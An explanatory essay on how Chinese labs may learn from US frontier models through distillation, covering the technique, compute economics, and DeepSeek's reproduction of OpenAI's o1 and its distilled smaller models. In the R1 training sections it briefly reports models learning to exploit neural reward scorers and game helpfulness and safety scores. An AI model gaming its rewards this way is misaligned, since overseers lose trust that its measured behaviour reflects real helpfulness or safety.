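# Distillation of US frontier AI models by Chinese labs and the fast-follower advantage

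## What distillation is and why following can cost less than leading

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Engineers call the model being trained the student and the other the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models, mostly to turn a large, expensive system into a smaller, cheaper one. Distillation has also been a political issue since early 2025, because OpenAI, Anthropic and later the US government have accused Chinese developers of using American models as teachers without permission, an accusation China disputes.

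The charge gets so much attention partly because it would explain why the US lead over Chinese models is smaller than its advantage in AI compute (the computing power for training and running models) would suggest. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. Yet on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, was only 93 days behind the best publicly available US models, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

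### The argument

One answer is that Chinese labs do not have to pay for everything that American labs paid for. In steps:

1. A lab at the frontier, the level of the most capable models of the day, cannot tell in advance which ideas will work. It pays for the experiments that fail as well as for those that succeed.
2. What the lab learns leaks to its rivals.
3. Using a leaked result costs less than finding it.
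4. So a lab that follows can reach the same level with less compute than the leader spent.

Few people doubt that leaders spend money on approaches that fail. People disagree about how much leaks to followers and how much a leak is worth. Leaks help a follower catch up only to the extent that they help the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) illustrates this with a tenfold gap in compute, which stays tenfold if both sides gain equally from the same trick.

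Followers can learn from a leading lab's methods, its open weights, or the outputs of its closed models. Published methods explain how to build a model, but the follower still has to build it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Methods also spread through gossip and job moves. Even an announcement without details helps, since a lab that knows something is possible can concentrate its effort on it. Open weights provide the trained model itself, which anyone can download and train further without paying for the earlier training. The outputs of a closed model fall between the two. They reveal neither the methods nor the parameters, but they are samples of the behaviour that the follower wants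 to reproduce.

American labs can read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, so recipes and weights flow in both directions. Learning from outputs is more one-sided, because the stronger model is usually the one worth learning from. That is a good reason for the debate to focus on distillation. But the argument that following can cost less than leading does not depend on anyone breaking rules, since reading a rival's paper is legal.

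Leakage need not be the whole explanation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI says he thinks Chinese labs are probably slightly more efficient than American ones because they have to be. He also thinks their approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are.

### Where a teacher comes in

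Training a language model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. It acquires its general knowledge at this stage, from an enormous body of text that includes much of the public internet. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, the model learns to imitate high-quality example answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself and receives a reward when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to use the same strategies again.

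The stages depend on each other. A model that never solves a problem receives no reward, so reinforcement learning can't improve it. A model that has already imitated some good solutions will sometimes succeed, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. A fairly small set of a teacher's answers can therefore help more than its size would suggest.

### Two meanings of the word

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. The term had a more specific meaning in that paper than it has in today's headlines.

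They started from the fact that a trained classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative. A classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The label "BMW" alone does not include this information.

The difficulty is that the informative numbers are often minute. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. For another 2 it might be the other way round. The ratios record which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but numbers so close to zero have almost no influence on the student's training. The remedy is to soften them. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$, and the softmax formula turns the scores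 into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Dividing every score by a larger $T$ brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 20, the 3 in this example goes from a millionth as probable as the 2 to half as probable, and the 7 goes from a billionth to a little over a third. The student trains at the same high temperature to reproduce these softened probabilities. After training, it uses a temperature of 1.

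On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, a large network trained by Hinton and colleagues made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another version of the experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they corrected a single number, the network's bias against answering "3", it got 98.6% of the 3s in the test right, although its only information about 3s came from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

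A language model ends in the same softmax, with one entry for every token in its vocabulary, so in principle a student could match the teacher's full list of probabilities at every position in a text. But customers of a closed model do not get that list. They send a prompt through an API, the interface to a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, and receive text, which contains only one token for each position. Lambert says this is why distillation in the strict sense is impossible through such an interface.

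What the customer can do is collect prompts and answers, and train the student to predict the answers. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to lower this quantity:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term takes the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, given everything before it. The loss is small when the student would probably have written the same thing. This is the same loss used in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the only difference is that the teacher model wrote the answers. Lambert prefers to call the practice synthetic data, and Epoch AI also considers "distillation" inaccurate here. But the loose usage has prevailed, including in the accusations against Chinese labs.

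The two methods are more similar than they look. Averaged over an endless supply of the teacher's answers, the second loss moves the student, at each position, towards the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1. Sampling is slow, however, because a continuation with a one-in-a-million chance appears only about once in a million samples, while the full list of probabilities shows it immediately. Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute that list, so a lab can still use the strict method with an open-weight teacher, preferably one that splits text into the same tokens as the student.

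### What a lab does with a teacher's outputs

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), divides the uses of a teacher model into four categories. CNAS is a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against the practice, so its claims about the damage need more caution than its account of how distillation works. The small examples here are hypothetical.

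The most obvious way to use the teacher is to have it write training examples. A lab that wants its model to be better at databases might ask the teacher for ten thousand realistic requests, such as listing every customer with no order since March, and a working query for each. The lab then fine-tunes its model directly on these pairs.

Reasoning traces, the step-by-step texts that many models write before a final answer, are a richer version of the same thing. Suppose a model is asked how many ways there are to make 10 pence from coins of 1, 2 and 5 pence. The answer, 10, teaches a student almost nothing. A trace that sorts the cases by the number of 5-pence coins, and finds six ways with none, three with one and one with two, demonstrates a method that works on other problems. US labs now mostly hide or summarise these traces, and OpenAI's dispute with DeepSeek was partly about whether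 DeepSeek had obtained them anyway.

A teacher can also clean existing data. For example, it can remove duplicates from a hundred thousand worked solutions collected from the web and flag errors such as a missing minus sign. The student's training set then need not include any text the teacher wrote. Lambert describes most distillation as fairly benign work of this kind, in which a lab uses many tokens to process text and get a few good ones.

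The last use is grading. For example, the student writes five summaries of a contract, and the teacher scores each against a checklist (are the parties and the end date right, and has the summary invented a clause?). The scores become the rewards in reinforcement learning. CNAS points out that it takes a strong model to check that somebody has moved a whole codebase to another programming language without breaking any of its features, but not to check that 1 + 2 = 3.

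The value per request varies so much across these uses that the number of exchanges between a lab and a rival's model is weak evidence of how much the lab gained. According to Interconnects, researchers have often found that adding a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Working out which outputs to use, and in what mixture, is itself a research problem.

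Reinforcement learning puts a firmer limit on distillation. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computation. The teacher model can supply only the problems and the grades. Because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, Lambert had expected distillation to fade as an issue.

He also points out that distillation saves a lab's own compute. Generating and filtering training text takes a lot of compute, and a lab that buys the text through an API does that part of the work on someone else's chips, paying as it goes instead of committing to a large cluster. For a Chinese lab that has money but cannot buy enough chips, this may be worth as much as anything it learns from the teacher model. American researchers without big clusters do much the same. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, used millions of chip-hours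 on outside machines to make synthetic data for its open model Olmo 3.

No mathematical limit prevents a student model from surpassing its teacher. At one point Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Claude Opus. Lambert attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus within the company. He thinks it is unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese lab will overtake the US frontier this way.

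### How much cheaper is following?

Economists compared the costs of innovation and imitation long before language models existed. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They compared the innovator's cost for each product with a rival's cost of imitating it legally, counting everything from applied research to factory equipment and the start of marketing. Mansfield later explained in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed estimates from the innovating firms.

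On average the imitator paid 65% of the innovator's cost and took 70% of the innovator's time, but for about half of the products the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products that was not in any patent. Patents did little to stop imitators. About 60% of the patented innovations had an imitator within four years, according to Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*.

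Saving a third of the cost is useful, but it would not come close to offsetting a ninefold gap in compute. There is some reason to expect a larger saving in AI. An imitator of a new chemical still has to build the plant. Mansfield attributed much of the variation in imitators' savings between products to the share of the innovator's costs spent on research, the part an imitator can best hope to skip. That share seems to be very large at an AI lab.

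The evidence comes from an Epoch AI analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). A final training run produces the model a company releases. Companies also use compute for earlier work, including trial runs, generating synthetic data, and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu could estimate the split between final runs and this earlier work for three companies: OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), which had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

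| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu AI, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |

These figures are rough. According to Epoch AI, the OpenAI total comes from press reports on investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The shares measure spending rather than computation, and the two can differ because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Some of the money under "everything else" paid for synthetic data and research towards later models, so that category doesn't measure only the cost of failure.

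Still, the split gives a sense of the largest saving that skipping experiments could bring. A follower that knew exactly what had worked for OpenAI, and ran no experiments of its own, would pay about a tenth of the original bill. Mansfield's average would have it paying two-thirds. So the two baselines put the saving anywhere between 1.5-fold and tenfold, which is an uncomfortably wide range when the question is whether it can make up for a ninefold gap. (Even a tenth is not a strict minimum, because a good teacher might shorten the final run as well.)

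If followers skip the experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending than of a leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu does not. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain, because around 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went to one video model. Excluding all the company's video models lowers the share to about 12%, although that calculation understates it. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to establish whether followers skip the experiments, which seems right.

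Epoch AI reads the same numbers more sceptically. It argues that because both Chinese companies spent several times as much on experiments and other research as on final runs, whatever leaked to them did not spare them the cost of finding things out for themselves. That is a fair point, but research's share of spending is a poor measure of savings, because a lab that saves money on one experiment can spend it on another and leave the share unchanged. In absolute terms, OpenAI spent roughly 24 times as much as Zhipu, and 41 times as much as MiniMax, on everything other than final runs. Savings from following may explain some of that difference, but some of it is surely because OpenAI was attempting more and produced better models.

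Comparing leaders and followers also means accounting for time. Even a follower that understood a leader's methods on the day of release would have to train a model with them. Epoch AI assumes this takes three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

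## How Chinese labs reproduced OpenAI's o1 reasoning model

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. About four months later two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released reasoning models, and DeepSeek's roughly matched o1 on published tests. Neither company had o1's weights or a description of how to build it. Their work is therefore a fairly good test of how much a follower can do with little more than an idea, although people dispute whether OpenAI's outputs also helped. DeepSeek has said that its model's success did not depend on them, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

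### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the general approach, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as it let the trained model think for longer. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 9% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI also published a few of the model's chains of thought as examples.

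OpenAI withheld most of what a rival would need to build o1: the training algorithm, the practice problems, the method for scoring answers, the model's size and the amount of compute. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning.

Still, the idea alone was valuable. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to a lot more training compute. A rival with few chips can copy an algorithmic advance more easily than an advance that depends on an enormous cluster.

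### The models that followed

Alibaba's Qwen team released a preview of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before the end of 2024. DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 both came out on 20 January 2025, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). That was 130 days after OpenAI announced o1.

The true lag is harder to measure. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so counting from the announcement understates the lag. But DeepSeek also had a working reasoning model before January. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in December, describes training the company's ordinary chat model, V3, partly on the outputs of an early model in the R1 series.

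R1 was close to o1, but probably not quite as good. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* counts 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek quoted scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six. Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better in general, because labs tend to publish results that make their own models look good. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems came out after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%. By the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had already announced o3, which it had trained with ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI thinks that comparison almost certainly counts only the reasoning stage of training.

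### Learning from right and wrong answers

DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been pre-trained. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning because it thought human examples might stop the model from finding better ways to reason.

The method needs questions whose answers a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of test cases. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check. It also did not use a neural network to score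 the reasoning, because it had found that a model learns to exploit such a network's mistakes during long training.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scored each answer against the rest of its group. If the $G$ answers to a question earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

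where std is the standard deviation. Take a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one step.

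If the first answer had been the only right one, its advantage would have been about +1.73, and each wrong answer's would have been about −0.58. So a rare success has a bigger effect than a common one. If all four answers are wrong, each has an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

GRPO also saves compute. The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict rewards, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in earlier work, so it did not have to guess which algorithm OpenAI was using.

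Over 10,400 training steps, with 512 answers in each, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That comes to about 5.3 million attempts. The answers grew longer as training went on, and the model increasingly checked and revised its own work, although DeepSeek had not fine-tuned it on examples of this. (It wasn't learning to reason from nothing, since V3-Base had seen a great deal of worked mathematics and code in pre-training.)

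### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore used it as a source of training examples for a second model, R1, which it built in four stages:

1. DeepSeek collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions. People and V3 rewrote them in a more conversational style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the results.
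2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but it made the reasoning easier to follow.
3. It had the resulting model answer many questions several times and kept only the correct answers. That produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
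4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with general requests, for which other models scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety scores only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use encouraged the model to game them.

Much of this is distillation within DeepSeek, with R1-Zero as the first teacher. The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* indicate what each part contributed. The o1 column is for the version of 17 December 2024, and DeepSeek took those scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

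| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% | not given |

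Reinforcement learning on checkable answers accounts for nearly all the gain in mathematics. The later training stages mostly made a narrow problem-solver usable as a product. R1 remained well behind o1 on factual recall, which reinforcement learning on mathematics and code was unlikely to fix.

### Knowing that it can be done

In Interconnects, Lambert takes R1 as further evidence that new technical recipes usually don't protect a leader for long, because a proof of concept or a leak is enough to spread the knowledge.

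A proof of concept helps partly by changing what a lab should conclude from its own failures. Suppose a lab gives a method a one-in-five chance of working and expects its small trials to fail half the time even if the method is sound. After three failed trials, the chance that the method works falls to about 3%, and giving up is reasonable. If the lab knew that a rival had made the method work, it would conclude from the same failures only that it had some detail wrong.

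DeepSeek's first reinforcement learning runs, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, consistently produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The answers got longer but repetitive. Substantial gains came only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. It also tried rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, and searching through possible solutions as DeepMind's AlphaGo searches through Go moves. Neither worked well enough at scale. A lab with no reason to think that plain reinforcement learning could succeed might have stopped at 16 billion parameters. o1 may have given DeepSeek that reason, but this is a guess, because DeepSeek doesn't say when these failures happened.

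DeepSeek may have been working on a similar method before OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. The model came out before o1's announcement, but the paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the experiment also came before it. If it did, DeepSeek found at least part of the method independently, and this case is weaker evidence of leakage than people usually assume.

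RoseTTAFold, the academic copy of AlphaFold 2, is a cleaner comparison because the dates are clear. Its developers knew only that DeepMind's design was a single system, trained end to end, that applied attention to sets of related protein sequences and had a dedicated module for the three-dimensional structure. They did not know the specific architecture, loss functions or training innovations, which DeepMind published in July 2021, on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute. Epoch AI suspects that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient overall. The outline was enough for the academics to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but not to match it in seven months. DeepSeek came closer to matching o1, with far more resources.

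### What following cost

The figure that made DeepSeek famous, about $5.6 million, is an estimate of the cost of training V3, not a record of what DeepSeek spent. Training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, so the full 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Two shorter stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

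DeepSeek added the figures for R1 in a later version of the paper. The table puts the two sets together.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
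| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

So the step from V3 to a model on o1's level cost $294,000, about a twentieth of what V3 had cost.

Two estimates support DeepSeek's reported cost for V3, though some commentators suspected the company of understating its costs. Epoch AI estimated the computation from the model's design. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which gives roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. For this to take the reported 2.664 million chip-hours, the chips must have run at only about 23% of their peak speed, so Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high. A separate calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours.

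The R1 figure is also plausible. Before DeepSeek disclosed it, Epoch AI had guessed it was about $1 million, with wide uncertainty. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives a similar figure for another Chinese reasoning model, MiniMax-M1, whose reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost about $530,000.

More importantly, the $5.9 million total leaves out several costs. DeepSeek states that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 figure excludes trials DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model using other chips, and it doesn't appear to cover the failed runs on smaller models. The total also omits salaries and overheads, and it uses a rental price for computing rather than the cost of buying and running a cluster. At MiniMax and Zhipu, final training runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of research and development compute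 spending. If DeepSeek's split was similar, the compute bill behind R1 was between $26 million and $48 million. This range is only illustrative, but it is probably closer to the true cost than $5.9 million.

*Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's open model, makes a related criticism of single dollar figures. Its own figure of $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips, mostly reflects the cost of applying a recipe the team had already worked out.

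### Comparing R1 with o1

OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train o1. Epoch AI estimates that training took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations for R1 and $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1, but it calls the o1 number a "speculative guesstimate". For that estimate, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute.

The estimates suggest that DeepSeek matched o1 with a tenth of the compute, which would be enough to cancel the ninefold US advantage. They show almost nothing about how much DeepSeek saved by following OpenAI's lead on reasoning, because almost all the compute in both estimates went into pre-training the base model. The comparison is therefore really between V3 and GPT-4o. V3 was the newer model, and several of the techniques that made it efficient were DeepSeek's own, such as a form of attention that the company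 had published in June 2024. Epoch AI also notes that V3 clearly outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B with about half the compute, and attributes the difference to better algorithms. Some of the tenfold gap, if it is real, therefore reflects good engineering and later timing.

Followers could also afford to match the first reasoning model because the leader had not yet spent much on the new method. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that reasoning training was at an early "crossover point", where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He expected companies to increase spending on this stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, so matching later models would take more than knowing the method.

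### What followers still pay for, and what leaders get back

A follower still has to do much of the work itself. Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty in making R1's reinforcement learning work lay in having a strong, cheap base model, which DeepSeek had spent 2024 developing. A follower also has to run its own experiments, because settings that suit one model may not suit another. *Olmo 3* reports that the theory of reinforcement learning for language models cannot yet predict good settings, so its developers had to run several experiments for each base model.

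Training took less time than the three months Epoch AI generally assumes. The main reinforcement learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 198 and 80 hours, or less than 12 days in total. The runs could be this short only because V3-Base already existed.

Leading labs also learn from the labs that follow them. According to Interconnects, research on reasoning models had no clear founding paper before R1. With R1, DeepSeek published the algorithm, the reward design and the approaches that had failed, and it released the weights under a licence that lets other companies build on the model and train on its outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic could use all of this as easily as any Chinese lab.

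Staff moves between US and Chinese labs probably benefit the US labs more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the American pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. People move in both directions between rich and poorer labs, and some carry ideas to the poorer ones, as when OpenAI staff moved to the French company Mistral.

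To gauge the general size of such spillovers, Epoch AI cites an economics paper in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology is associated with a 2–3% rise in a company's own market value. Epoch AI admits that market value is a poor proxy for compute, but one would expect a larger effect if copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

Better-funded rivals can also act on a public clue faster. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had its own reasoning training working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. That isn't directly comparable to the four months DeepSeek took, because getting a method to work internally is easier than releasing a finished model. But if the story is true, the announcement helped at least one well-funded American lab as well as the Chinese ones.

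## What training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did for smaller models

When DeepSeek released R1, it also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Because DeepSeek owned R1 and published the method, these models are some of the best public evidence of how much capability a model can gain from training on another model's outputs.

### Six students of one teacher

DeepSeek began with six open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and two from Meta's Llama 3 series. It fine-tuned each on the 804,745 examples it had assembled for R1's own training. These included correct solutions from an intermediate version of R1 and more general material. Three-quarters of the examples were mathematics and programming problems.

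The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, about 4.3 billion in total. Each student was trained on them for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter student took about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than a thousandth of what V3's pre-training took.

The table gives the results from *DeepSeek-R1* on three tests: the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). It also includes Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's own chat version of the 32-billion-parameter model, to show roughly where a student started. The scores for that model come from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

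| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
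| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The smallest distilled models fall behind R1 mainly on the harder tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gets 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 36% of its score on the AIME. On GPQA, where guessing would get about 25%, it scores 33.8%. Most of the decline comes below 14 billion parameters. The AIME score drops three points between the 32-billion and 14-billion models, then another 14 points between the 14-billion and 7-billion models.

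The students' performance did not depend on size alone. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse on the AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. DeepSeek built the two smallest Qwen students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, which gave them an advantage. The 32-billion-parameter student is also not as small compared with R1 as it seems, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

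Part of what the students lack is reliability, since they can often find R1's answers but not on every attempt. If a model attempts each AIME problem 64 times and submits its most common answer, the 70-billion-parameter student gets 86.7%, the same as R1 with majority voting, and even the 7-billion-parameter student gets 83.3%.

### Copying compared with trial and error

These scores alone don't show that the teacher was necessary, because a 32-billion-parameter model might have done as well by learning from its own attempts, as R1-Zero had. DeepSeek tested this by training the same Qwen base model directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps.

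| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model outscored the one trained by reinforcement learning on all four tests, by nearly 26 points on the AIME. Training the student by distillation also took much less computation. The reinforcement learning run generated more than five million answers, at 512 per step, while the distilled model learned from 800,000 that already existed. The comparison looks fair, since the model trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size.

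*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support. It found that distillation with only 920 examples clearly beat reinforcement learning applied directly to the same base model, and it attributes the difference to more flexible reasoning in the distilled model.

So training a mid-sized model on a stronger model's outputs can improve it more than applying reinforcement learning to it directly, at least with the methods of early 2025. This result is limited in scope for several reasons.

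The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher model. DeepSeek had to train V3 and R1 before smaller models could be trained on R1's outputs. Distillation is cheap for a follower because someone else has already paid to train the teacher.

The student models were also much smaller than the frontier models of the time. DeepSeek had shown with R1-Zero that V3-Base could improve greatly without a teacher, so a model of that size needs one less. DeepSeek did not test how much more V3-Base would have improved with a stronger teacher, which is the question that matters most for a lab trying to reach the frontier.

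A lab can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that applying reinforcement learning to the distilled models brought "significant further gains", but it gives no figures. It concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

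The smaller models were trained on R1's complete reasoning traces. A lab copying a closed American model would usually get only a summary of the reasoning, or none.

### Why imitation looked like a dead end in 2023

Two years earlier, the best-known study of the subject, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), had reached almost the opposite conclusion. Developers had been fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The researchers trained their own copies to test these claims.

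"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" trained copies of ChatGPT from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and from Meta's first LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion. The main training set was a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, and the amount of data varied from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

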